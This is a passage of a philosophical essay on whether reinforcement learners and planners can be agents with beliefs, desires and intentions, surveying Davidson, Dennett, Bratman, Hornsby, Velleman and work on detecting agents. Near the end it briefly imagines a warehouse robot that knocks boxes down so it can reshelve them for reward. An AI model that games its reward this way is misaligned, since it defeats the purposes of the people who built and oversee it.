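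Both replies also exclude the two-route planner, which has so few states that anyone can do its calculations on paper. Butlin, however, holds that a planner that learns its model acts for reasons, however small the task. An interpretationist would see a stronger case for agency in a planner that kept finding new routes through a large, changing maze, where no short description of its mechanism would predict the route.

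List says that we should regard a system as making choices only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks a chess computer fails this test, because we can describe it as a function that takes each position on the board to the next one. But he concedes in a footnote that this description may not get rid of choice if stating the function requires the program's own measure of how good each position is. He also says that a system could qualify if it is too complex for other explanations to be practical, which is hard to reconcile with his verdict on chess. By that standard a strong chess program should qualify, as Dennett had argued, because no one can write out its function for every position or follow its calculations during a game.

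Which predictions are practical also depends on who is making them. A cleverer observer might predict the chess program from its design, and the program would still have its goals. List can explain this because he treats the difficulty of predicting it that way only as evidence that it has goals. Dennett can reply that the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

### Systems that would adapt

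*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses an experiment to identify agents instead of relying on an observer. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its outputs had different effects on the world. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

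Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the ice should aim left in order to slip right. The figures also swap if the experimenters leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese on the left.

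Further experiments can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If it stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should stop adjusting to where the cheese is, since nothing it chooses can make a difference. If it keeps adjusting, it does so for some reason other than the consequences.

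These tests consider more than the pattern in a system's actual behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object to an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if assuming it has a goal compresses the description of its behaviour. They argue that a single choice between left and right is too short to compress, and that the proposal could count the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock's "behaviour" happens to be ideal.

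An ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching in the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not once engineers have frozen it. Butlin disagrees about frozen policies, because he thinks the learning that shaped a policy still explains its outputs.

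Kenton and colleagues describe agents as systems moved by reasons, which resembles Davidson's account. But their test detects that behaviour depends on its consequences without identifying the state responsible. A thermostat, for example, works as it does because of its maker's expectations about heaters. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that reasons shape the behaviour, but weaker evidence that those reasons are the system's own.

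### Agency relative to a frame

The test also requires someone to choose which variables to include in the model. Kenton and colleagues consider a learner with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward for each output and an actor that uses those estimates to pick an output. A model that includes the estimates contains two agents, one whose goal is to pick outputs the critic rates highly and one whose goal is to make the estimates accurate. A coarser model of the same learner, which leaves out the estimates, contains one agent, whose goal is reward.

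Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this. They start from a four-part definition, in which an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A frame is a set of four choices that let an observer judge whether a system meets each part.

| Part of the definition | What the observer chooses | Example |
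|---|---|---|
| Distinct from its surroundings | A boundary | A person's stick may count as part of the person or of the environment |
| Source of its actions | A reference object, such as a set of causal variables | Different variables can reveal an agent or none |
| Has a goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones | A thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20° |
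| Adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input |

A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions. Since whether it meets each condition depends on a choice, Abel and colleagues conclude that whether it is an agent does too. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

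The third choice has a mathematical basis. Researchers who try to infer a system's reward from its behaviour have long known that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Behaviour therefore never determines a goal without some further principle. But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of principle arbitrary, and their examples don't support that. Saying that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock predicts nothing that physics doesn't. They suggest Dennett's criterion of usefulness as a possible rule for choosing frames, and if such a rule ranks some frames above others, the choice isn't arbitrary.

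Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse heading for cheese wants this cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants it now or would settle for later. Each answer may fit everything the mouse has done so far. Experimenters could test this by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal, but more questions would always remain. The same is true of people, though. Larry may never have considered whether he wanted a haircut from Gus in particular, but nobody infers from this that he didn't want a haircut.

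Their example of a maze without cheese is more troubling for anyone who relies on how well behaviour fits a goal. In that maze, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the behaviour of a mouse that searches hard fits the goal no better than that of a mouse that wanders about. A realist can say that the searching mouse has a desire the other lacks. An interpretationist has to appeal to what each mouse would do in a maze with cheese, and so to dispositions the mice are not currently showing.

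Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents because sorting points into two groups does not involve pursuing a goal, and because an engineer can read R-Max's goal directly from its table of rewards.

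Dependence on a frame doesn't by itself make agency unreal. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but its speed relative to either is a fact. A realist can likewise accept that the actor and critic are two agents under one description and parts of a single agent under another. Where to draw the system's boundary is a harder problem, because the fifth condition requires the beliefs and desires to belong to the system itself. A frozen network and its training process, taken together, may adapt and pursue a goal while the network alone does neither. A realist who thinks that the network acts therefore needs a reason for drawing the boundary around the network.

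## The case that beliefs, desires and intentions demand more

Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer wants to win. Davidson, who held that desires cause actions, thought that the computer has no desires and, strictly speaking, doesn't even play chess. Other philosophers who accept the causal theory have given further reasons to deny that machines have the states it requires.

In two essays from 1990, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson argued that moving a bishop as part of a game requires a reason, which takes a desire to win and a belief that the move may help. Wanting to win requires some idea of what winning is, in chess and elsewhere, so a player must also understand what a rule is and that people do some things for their own sake. Ordinary desires compete with one another, change with experience and weaken after repeated frustration. Davidson concluded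 that a creature with one desire must have many.

He thought the same about beliefs. A computer may store the information that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays, but it can't know this without also knowing things like what flights are and where Turin is. Someone could add those facts, and Davidson saw no certain reason in principle why a computer couldn't think. But he held that until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, it can contain representations of facts and goals without believing or wanting anything. The two-route planner is clearly such a system, because it stores the information that Right leads to B and that Up earns 10 but has nothing else that could make these into beliefs about a route or a prize.

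### Language

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that only a creature with a language can have beliefs or desires. One of his examples, adapted from Norman Malcolm, is a dog that chases a cat up a tree. We say the dog believes the cat went up the tree. The tree is a maple, but does the dog believe the cat went up a maple? Davidson thought that what a belief is about depends on its place among countless other beliefs, such as that trees are plants and that they burn, and few people would credit a dog with those.

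Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, treats this as a minor argument. Even if beliefs have definite contents and sentences do too, it doesn't follow that only language could give beliefs their contents. Davidson's main argument has three steps:

1. A creature that has any attitude of this kind, such as a desire, a hope or a fear, has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
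3. A creature that has the concept of a belief has a language.

The second step rests on the idea that believers must be able to recognise that they were wrong. The teaching guide *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with the hammer orchid, part of which looks like a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. Whether a wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to mate or to produce young, and for a wasp there is no such distinction. A man fooled in this way could have a false belief, but the wasp is merely behaving in a certain way.

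For the third step, Davidson held that we get the idea of a mistake by comparing our responses with other people's. In the guide's example, two monkeys scream whenever they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a response that doesn't fit what is there. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake, and suffer for it, without being able to think that it had made a mistake.

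Roskies replies that the argument relies on an ambiguity in "the concept of a belief". In the strictest sense, having this concept means being able to tell that someone else has a false belief, which most psychologists think children can do at about four. But two-year-olds say things like "I want the green monkey!", and nobody doubts that they want it. So the second step is false on this reading of the concept. But since these children can talk, they don't refute Davidson's conclusion that belief requires language.

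In the weakest sense, having the concept just means understanding that things can differ from how one takes them to be. Davidson suggested surprise as a test for it. Roskies cites Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments, in which five-month-old infants watched someone put one toy behind a screen and then another. The infants looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. Monkeys also look longer at results that violate their expectations. If this is surprise, then the third step is false, because neither infants nor monkeys have a language.

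But the two-route learner also passes a test this easy. The first time it goes Up, it gets 10 where it expected 0, and it revises its estimate. Roskies says that an infant who compares a mental image with the scene, and trusts the scene, may count as having the weak concept. By that standard, the learner seems to count too. Davidson could say that real surprise involves the thought that one was wrong, but then long looks don't show that infants are surprised. So the infant experiments either fail to answer Davidson or answer him in a way that makes his requirement trivial for reward-trained systems to meet.

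Roskies also considers a middle sense, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Low-ranking primates approach food near a dominant male only when he can't see it, which suggests they keep track of what he sees. This behavior is better evidence against Davidson, because no simple prediction error obviously explains it. It doesn't help the case for the two-route learner, which has no other agents to keep track of.

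Davidson denied that producing fluent text is enough to qualify a machine as a thinker. He made the argument in an essay on Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. Sensible answers show that some thinking lies behind them, but a programmer may have done it. Davidson wanted the interrogator to watch the machine deal with objects that both of them could observe, though he thought even this might not be enough. A machine might say "That's a dog" whenever a dog came into range and mean nothing by it, because a programmer had supplied the response and the machine had learned nothing from dogs. "Thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort," he wrote. A system that learns by acting in its environment comes closer to having such a history than one that engineers program by hand.

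### Information that can serve any purpose

Philosophers who want to credit some animals with beliefs set a more modest requirement. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, point out that no two people have exactly the same beliefs either, so an explanation that cites a belief can hardly depend on an exact match. If Davy comes home from school crying, and his mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict, she has explained his tears even if he has no idea that the teacher is Mexican. We can explain the dog's behavior just as well without deciding whether it has thoughts about maples.

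Starzak and Newen hold that a state counts as a belief because it is not tied to any one response. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. By contrast, when certain ants smell oleic acid on a dead nestmate, they carry the body out of the nest, and we can predict this without knowing anything else about them.

Learning doesn't by itself produce such independence. The piping plover, a ground-nesting bird, fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its young. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but it gives the same display to anything it still takes for a predator. Ruth Millikan calls states like the plover's "pushmi-pullyu representations" because they describe the situation and direct the response at the same time.

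*What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2020) describes birds that hide worms and peanuts. If they get hungry within a few hours, they go to the worms, which they prefer. Once enough time has passed for the worms to spoil, they go to the peanuts instead. Rats can also learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning, there will be chocolate in another arm at midday. To do this, they must combine information about food, place and time.

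From cases like these, Starzak and Newen draw three conditions for having beliefs:

1. The system has informational states that are sufficiently separate from its motives, and that it can combine with one another and with different motives.
2. These states have some structure, typically with parts that stand for objects, properties or substances.
3. The system notices new information, groups it with what it already has on the same subject, and revises its states in the light of new evidence.

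The model-free learner fails the first condition. Its estimate of 9 for going Right combines where Right leads with how good it is to get there, and the learner can use the number only to choose or to update other estimates. In this respect it resembles the plover. The planner stores the two separately, so it can recombine them when a payoff changes. But "B" is just a label with no parts, and a lookup table can't group similar situations. A robot that stored a key's colour, shape and position separately, and could use each fact for different goals, would come closer.

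Starzak and Newen think that states can be more or less belief-like, so the planner could meet their conditions to some degree. Dung adopts these conditions for artificial systems and finds it conceivable that some present or near-future model-based learners meet them. The conditions therefore divide reward-trained systems in much the same way as the experiments on changed payoffs do, and for a similar reason.

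*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring that at least some of an animal's representations have a language-like structure and that the animal form, store and update them roughly as people do. One sign would be cognitive dissonance, such as valuing something more because it took effort to get, which researchers have observed in several species. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* concludes that a vast number of species probably have beliefs and that bees may be among them, but that the boundary is fuzzy.

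Researchers still dispute how many animals meet the first of these criteria. According to the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026), Jean-Rémy Hochmann argues that children represent relations in a language-like way only once they learn words for them, and that younger infants use something more like maps. Nina Kazanina, however, finds the ingredients of a language of thought in rodent brains.

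The second criterion would be hard for machines to meet. A planner that kept and revised its information well, but never came to value a prize more because of the effort it took, would look less like a believer. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* accepts that this privileges human psychology, and defends it as a starting point for studying a natural kind whose best-understood example is human. That starting point is reasonable, but it doesn't show that every feature of human belief is essential to belief, and valuing what took effort may be peculiar to brains like ours.

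### Reflecting on one's reasons

Dung thinks that even genuine beliefs may not be reasons for the system that has them. This is part of an account in which agency has five dimensions, so a system can be more of an agent in some respects than in others.

| Dimension | What it involves | A reinforcement learner playing a video game |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations, or, at a higher level, choosing by represented outcomes | At least minimal |
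| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and relying on what it has learned | At least minimal |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Low, since its world is virtual |
| Planning | Learning what is useful as a means, and planning far ahead | At least minimal |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Not among Dung's examples, which are humans and perhaps intelligent animals |

People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on the other four dimensions. A robot that chose its movements at random might be autonomous and efficacious in a loose sense, but Dung wouldn't call it an agent, because it would have no goals. Of the five dimensions, only intentionality corresponds to what the standard theory tries to explain.

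Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them as a result. The two-route planner can't do this. It can correct its record of what Up earns, but it can't assess whether points are worth pursuing. But Dung offers the proposal as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way, so the planner's failure to meet it doesn't settle whether the planner has reasons.

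If the requirement were necessary, it would be too strong for the standard theory. Toddlers do things on purpose before they can reflect on why. Davidson describes a man with a yen to drink paint who doesn't endorse the yen, even as he drinks. Dung takes the idea of representing reasons as reasons from Christine Korsgaard, whose theory of agency isn't causal. *Constructing Our Moral World*, a dissertation that defends her approach, describes it as teleological and contrasts it with Davidson's. A causal theorist would need an independent argument for borrowing the requirement.

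The best argument for demanding more is that something must distinguish a person's reasons from the calculations in their motor system. But Starzak and Newen's first condition may already do this. My belief that the floor is wet can combine with my other beliefs to affect how I walk, what I say and whether I buy a mop. The calculations that keep me upright can't combine with my beliefs like this, so they aren't beliefs of mine, whether or not I ever reflect on my reasons.

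### Intentions that settle the matter

A system might have beliefs and desires, and even be able to reflect on them, without ever settling on what to do. On Bratman's theory, an intention ends deliberation about whether to do something and starts deliberation about how to do it.

The two-route planner has nothing that plays this role. At A it calculates that Right is better and goes Right. At B it has no earlier decision to carry out, so it calculates again from scratch, and would do so even if B offered a dozen options.

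A robot halfway between two charging points might estimate the value of each at every step. If it puts the left one at 10 and the right one at 9.8, it sets off to the left. If a slightly noisy reading then reverses the order, it turns round, and it may go back and forth like this until its battery dies. An engineer could fix the problem by making the robot keep to its choice unless the alternative became better by at least 1, and search only for routes to the charging point it had chosen. It would then have a state that controls its movements, resists reconsideration and directs its further planning, which are the features Bratman asks for. His requirement excludes simple planners, but it doesn't seem to exclude machines in general.

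*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a paper for the same 2026 conference as Hochmann's and Kazanina's talks, argues that reinforcement learning undermines Bratman's account of people as well. It proposes that to plan is to simulate the outcomes of future decisions using a model of the environment. In a typical experiment, a person makes a first choice that affects, with some probability, which options come next. People's first choices often depend on those probabilities and on the value of the later options, as they would if people ran such simulations.

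If planning is simulation, it is the same process as deliberation, so an intention can form no earlier than the plan. The simulation also evaluates an end through the steps that lead to it, so people don't choose an end first and look for means afterwards. Choosing to have a drink and choosing how to move one's arm towards the glass can be parts of a single calculation, at different levels of detail.

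This seems right about many quick choices but is less convincing about the person in Bratman's example who needs a dentist. She may well have imagined the appointment before deciding to make one, but she probably didn't simulate every bus she might catch. Next week she will work out which bus to take without reconsidering whether to go. The experiments show how people compare options, but they don't rule out decisions that last from one comparison to the next.

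A defender of the simulation view could answer that the patient does ask again, and gets the same answer each time because clean teeth are still worth having. The two accounts make different predictions about the morning of the appointment, when the drill seems much worse than it did a week earlier. If she simply recalculates, she will cancel as soon as staying at home seems better. If she has an intention in Bratman's sense, she may go anyway, because she isn't reconsidering. People do both, so neither account is likely to explain every case.

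If people plan as *Plans, Planning, and Intention* suggests, the planner's lack of a separate intention is no reason to deny that it acts, since we often act without one too. If Bratman is right, the planner has at most the beginnings of intentional action. Philosophers who explain intentions by beliefs and desires, as Sinhababu does, will judge the planner by whether it has those two states.

### Goals that undo one another

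The requirements so far concern particular states, but a system's goals also have to fit together. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists about mental states have overlooked this. Interpretationists already require some unity, because they ascribe goals only when those goals predict a system's behaviour well, and no set of goals would do that if the behaviour kept defeating itself. Realists look for states inside the system, and each of these can represent a goal however badly it fits with the others.

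Shea imagines himself at a buffet. He wants to eat, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, so he doesn't gorge himself. This requires him to weigh the two goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If he put food first at one moment and reputation first the next, he would keep undoing what he had just achieved, even if he were good at working out the best way to pursue each goal. Shea adds that this danger grows as a system gets better at pursuing many goals, and that people are often inconsistent in this way. He therefore treats having mechanisms for coherence as a matter of degree.

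A warehouse robot could lack them altogether. Suppose it has two planners that take turns. One has the goal of a clear floor and lifts a box onto a shelf. The other has the goal of an empty shelf and puts the box back on the floor. The robot moves the same box up and down all day. Yet a goal and a prediction make each movement reasonable and cause it in the normal way, so each movement seems to meet the first four of the five conditions.

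Training with a single reward signal tends to prevent this, because it puts every outcome on one scale. If a clear floor earned 3 points a minute and an empty shelf earned 2, a well-trained robot would leave the box on the shelf. Shea says engineers can produce unity through a system's design or its training. But a system that trades off its goals consistently in the situations it trained on may still trade them off badly in others.

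A causal theorist might object that the box-moving robot acts intentionally each time, just as a dieter does who eats a cake at noon and skips dinner to make up for it. This seems right about single actions, which the standard theory aims to explain. Shea's point is more relevant to the fifth condition. We can say that the dieter's two desires belong to one person because they usually affect each other, even when one temporarily outweighs the other. The robot's two goals never affect each other, so we could just as naturally describe it as two agents sharing an arm.

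### Consciousness and life

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that an agent must have mental states that cause what it does, and that a machine could be a moral agent only if it were conscious. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that even an autonomous weapon that always did what morality required wouldn't do it for the right reasons. They held that a machine couldn't act for a reason at all, whether that takes a belief and a desire, as one view has it, or regarding some fact as a reason, as another does.

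If states count as beliefs and desires because of what they do, then anyone who denies that a machine has them must identify something its states can't do. It isn't enough to point out that the states came from training or belong to a machine. Davidson thought that the material makes no difference in principle, and that he wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. Denying that machines have beliefs and desires is more plausible if having such attitudes requires consciousness.

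The standard theory doesn't include that requirement. The woman who poisons Charles may act from malice she isn't aware of, and that malice still explains what she does. Someone might reply that she is at least a conscious being, and that nothing can want anything unless it can feel something. This claim about what desires are would make consciousness part of the first condition. It may be true, but it doesn't follow from the causal theory, so a defender would have to argue for it separately.

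Others tie agency to life. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that an agent is a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an agent regulates its exchanges with its environment and maintains itself through its metabolism. Even bacteria do this, and in that sense they have the goal of continuing to exist, though they don't represent it. Existing artificial systems have no metabolism, so they lack even this minimal agency.

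Butlin also writes about minimal agency but reaches nearly the opposite result. His account includes the two-route learner and would exclude a bacterium that had learned nothing. Each account may pick out something real, but neither analyses intentional action. A causal theorist can therefore accept that bacteria are agents of one sort and still ask whether anything causes a chess program's moves in the way that Larry's desire for a haircut caused his trip to Gus's.

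Metabolic self-maintenance also seems to be the wrong goal for the standard theory to require. A person on hunger strike acts intentionally and for a reason while risking her survival. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that she has other goals only because she is a living thing that once had the goal of maintaining itself. Human desires may have arisen that way, but it doesn't follow that all desires must.

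## The objection that causal theories leave the agent out

On the standard theory, Larry's desire and belief cause his trip to Gus's. Some philosophers object that if these states cause the trip, there is nothing left for Larry to do. Adding more states wouldn't help, since they would also just be things going on inside him. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1986 that there seems to be no room for agency in a world of nerve impulses, chemical reactions and moving bones. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent, and it arises for people regardless of what we conclude about machines.

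### Hornsby on events and agents

Hornsby (2004) states the objection in *Agency and Actions*: "In the standard story no-one ever does anything." She begins with people who do something intentionally without moving, such as a woman who decides not to take a chocolate, or another who lets the phone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed. Neither woman makes a bodily movement for a desire to cause, yet we explain what they do in the usual way. If a performer spoiled a show because she wanted revenge on the producer, that desire explains what she did whether she drugged the star's drink or failed to turn up. Hornsby concludes that such explanations are about a person and why she did what she did, and never about why an event occurred.

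A causal theorist can reply that mental states still make a difference in these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randolph Clarke holds that people who intentionally omit to do something usually have an intention not to do it, and that this intention plays an important causal role. The woman with the phone would probably have answered it if she hadn't wanted quiet. Her case calls for a wider account of what desires can explain, but it doesn't show that desires aren't causes. Hornsby herself accepts that explanations of what people do are causal, but she denies that they describe one item inside a person acting on another.

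Her other argument concerns what agents cause. When a driver slams on the brakes, she causes the car to stop, and so does her slamming on the brakes. Hornsby infers that agents cause the results of their actions, not the actions themselves. The standard theory identifies the action with a bodily movement, such as the movement of the driver's foot. But that movement is another result the driver brings about. A foot's moving is not anyone's doing anything, so Hornsby thinks a theory that replaces the driver's moving her foot with the foot's moving leaves out both the action and the driver.

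Hornsby is right that a foot can move without anyone moving it, but the standard theory doesn't count such a movement as an action. Davidson could also accept that the driver caused the car to stop, and then say what her causing it consisted in: she wanted to stop, she believed that the pedal would stop the car, and this desire and belief led her foot to press it. Hornsby replies that we can't tell which events are the driver's actions unless we already know what she herself caused. This reply, like the problem of deviant causal chains, is a reason to doubt that the theory can define agency in more basic terms. The reply is a much weaker reason to doubt that people's desires cause what they do.

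### Desires that a person disowns

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children are wantons too. The unwilling addict has a desire about his desires, or a second-order desire. He wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it.

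The unwilling addict still wants the drug, believes his dealer has some, and goes to the dealer because of this desire and belief. David Velleman argued in 1992 that the standard theory therefore describes, at best, a defective kind of action, in which attitudes produce behaviour without the agent's taking part. Speaks writes in *Velleman’s self-referential theory of action* (2004) that Velleman also relied on unconscious motives. For example, a man may offend a friend because of a wish he doesn't know he has, and we wouldn't say he offended the friend intentionally.

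Requiring a second-order desire to support the first doesn't help, because a person can disown the second-order desire too. Gary Watson suggested looking to a person's values instead, but Velleman replied that people can also be alienated from their values. Someone with a strict upbringing might feel guilty whenever she rests and regard the value behind the guilt as her parents' rather than her own.

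Velleman therefore looked for an attitude that nobody can stand back from. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, that is, to do what makes sense to oneself. This desire is at work whenever a person examines her other motives, and it adds its force to the ones that seem to justify acting. She can't suppress it without also suppressing her capacity to act, so Velleman concluded that it plays the agent's role. Speaks objects that the proposal conflates two desires. Perhaps nobody can act without wanting to act for some reason, but that desire doesn't determine which motive a person acts on. A desire to act for the best reason could determine this, but people can lose it and still be agents.

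Michael Bratman tries to repair the causal theory by adding policies about which desires to count as reasons. For example, someone might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge when she decides what to do, and part of the policy is that she does this because of the policy itself. Bratman argues that such policies help to make her the same agent over time, and that this gives them the authority to determine where she stands. Hornsby doubts that ordinary people have such policies. She thinks a considerate person has at most a policy of being considerate, and that the person's self-control isn't limited to times when a policy takes effect. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby rejects the whole search for an agent among the workings of the mind and says we should look instead at the agent's place in the world.

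Alfred Mele thinks Velleman's problem doesn't require repairing the causal theory. Agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither, so a desire can't be the agent. The agent is just the human being who acts. The unwilling addict does take part in what he does, though defectively, and Mele suggests calling this the problem of the shrinking agent.

Mele's reply seems right about the addict, who has to find the money, remember the address and knock on the door. Frankfurt also granted that both of the addict's desires are literally his own. The fifth condition, that the states belong to the system itself, requires only this literal ownership. Whether the addict endorses his craving matters to whether he governs himself, but that is a separate question that the standard theory isn't meant to answer.

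### Agents and acts of will as causes

Other philosophers respond to the problem of the disappearing agent by treating the agent as a cause in its own right. Roderick Chisholm, in a 1964 lecture, started from Aristotle's example of a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. Muscles also move the hand, and brain events move the muscles. Chisholm held that if the man is responsible for what he does, then the man himself causes at least one of these events, probably one in his brain, and no other event causes it. Each of us, when we act, is then "a prime mover unmoved". Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, prefers the phrase "not wholly moved movers" and argues that the view is compatible with explaining actions by reasons.

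*Agent Causation and Acting for Reasons* traces the disagreement to whether the cause of an action is a mental event, as causal theorists hold, or the person, as agent-causal theorists hold. In a basic action, the relation between person and action is supposed to be primitive, meaning that it can't be analysed or reduced to relations between events.

C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that if agents themselves cause their actions, the timing of those actions is mysterious. Larry exists all morning, so his existence can't explain why he sets off at ten and not at nine. If he set off at ten because he noticed the time, an event seems to explain his leaving. Clarke has raised a different worry, that things have their causal powers because of their properties. A brick breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast. The cause then seems to be the brick's having those properties, which would make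 causation by things a form of causation by states and events.

Davidson thought that citing the agent as a cause explains nothing. Chisholm had considered a similar complaint, that there seems to be no difference between an event's just happening and an agent's causing it. He replied that the same complaint applies to causation between events, since all we can add to saying that one event followed another is that the earlier one caused the later one. But experimenters can often remove an event and see whether its supposed effect still occurs. They can't do this with an agent, because nobody can remove the agent while leaving the agent's beliefs, desires and brain in place.

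Volitionists such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann hold that a bodily movement is an action if an act of will, or volition, causes it in the right way. On their view, the volition itself has no cause and is an act by nature. Gilbert Ryle objected in 1949 that if a movement needs an act of will to make it an action, then the act of will needs another, and so on without end. A volitionist can answer that volitions need nothing more to make them acts, but this takes for granted what a theory of action should explain, which is how a person controls what happens. It also fits badly with the common assumption that volitions take place in the brain, where every event seems to have some cause.

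Nagel, Christine Korsgaard and others hold that we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do, and that no theory of causes could explain it. Their critics reply that this doesn't explain what most needs explaining, how people control their movements in a world where other events cause those movements.

### What follows for machines

Chisholm's view seems to exclude the two-route planner, because an earlier physical event causes each change in a computer's memory. A random number generator might add an event that nothing determined, but not an agent who caused it. However, if brain events all have earlier causes too, the same argument shows that people don't act. Chisholm would exempt people, because he was confident that they are responsible for some of what they do, but he would then need a reason not to exempt the planner. Frankfurt complained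 that nothing in Chisholm's account makes it less likely that a rabbit performs the miracle of agent causation when it moves its leg, and one could say the same of a robot moving its gripper. Since agent causation is primitive, no description of a machine's workings could show whether it is present, and volitions raise the same difficulty.

Hornsby holds that agents make a difference by exercising their capacities, and that they draw on causal knowledge, such as the driver's knowledge of what the pedal does. Her view implies that finding the right internal states in a machine and tracing their effects would not be enough to show that it acts. It does not settle whether any machine does act, and the planner's record that Right leads to B may or may not be causal knowledge of the kind she means.

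Velleman's and Bratman's repairs have clearer consequences. The planner's rule of taking the output with the highest total does something like what Velleman's desire does, because it settles which output wins and the planner couldn't choose without it. But the rule is not a desire to do what makes sense, and the planner cannot check whether its choices make sense. Bratman's policies would be easier to build. Engineers could give a delivery robot a rule that speed counts for nothing near children, let the rule control which goals enter its planning, and have it keep the rule for years. It is harder to say whether the robot would then follow the rule because it had that policy, as Bratman requires. A machine without such policies would be no worse off than a young child, whose behaviour Bratman counts as motivated although it falls short of full agency.

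In its general form, the objection applies to people as well as machines. If explaining action by states and events leaves out the agent, the standard theory is false of everyone, and we would need a different theory to decide whether machines can act. Anyone who wants to use the objection against machines alone has to say what people contribute to action beyond their beliefs and desires, and then show that machines can't contribute it.

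### Ends that someone else supplied

A more specific complaint is that a machine's ends belong to the people who made it. Engineers decided that Up would earn 10 points, so perhaps the planner is only pursuing their ends.

The fifth condition excludes cases like the jiggled coffee cup, where the desire behind the movement is someone else's. A remote-controlled robot is such a case, because the operator's desires guide each movement as it happens. The planner is not, because it would still go Right if its engineers were away, forgot about it or stopped caring about the points. It would go Left if someone changed its record of what Up earns. The engineers' wishes explain how the record got there, but it doesn't follow that the record is part of their minds rather than part of the planner's workings.

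A machine can also pursue a goal that its engineers don't have. Suppose they want a tidy warehouse and reward a robot for each box it puts on a shelf. A robot that planned well might knock boxes down so that it could shelve them again. The goal that explains this behavior is to shelve as many boxes as possible. Nobody at the company has that goal, so if it belongs to anyone, it belongs to the robot.

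People don't choose their first ends either. Larry got his hunger and his interest in what others think of him from evolution, and he learned what counts as tidy hair from his upbringing. If he had to choose a desire for it to be his own, he would need an earlier desire to guide the choice, and he would have to have chosen that one too. Galen Strawson uses a regress of this kind to argue that nobody is truly morally responsible. The same reasoning about ownership would imply that nobody has any desires of their own.

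Parents often have purposes for their children, but if they bring up a daughter to love music, the love of music is still hers. It is therefore a weak objection that designers have purposes for their machines, whereas evolution has none for us. A stronger objection is that the daughter may one day question what her parents taught her. That ability is important, but she will question it in the light of other things she cares about, which also came from somewhere. And a two-year-old's desire for a green toy monkey is the child's own, even though the child can't question it.

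### Making a mechanism one's own

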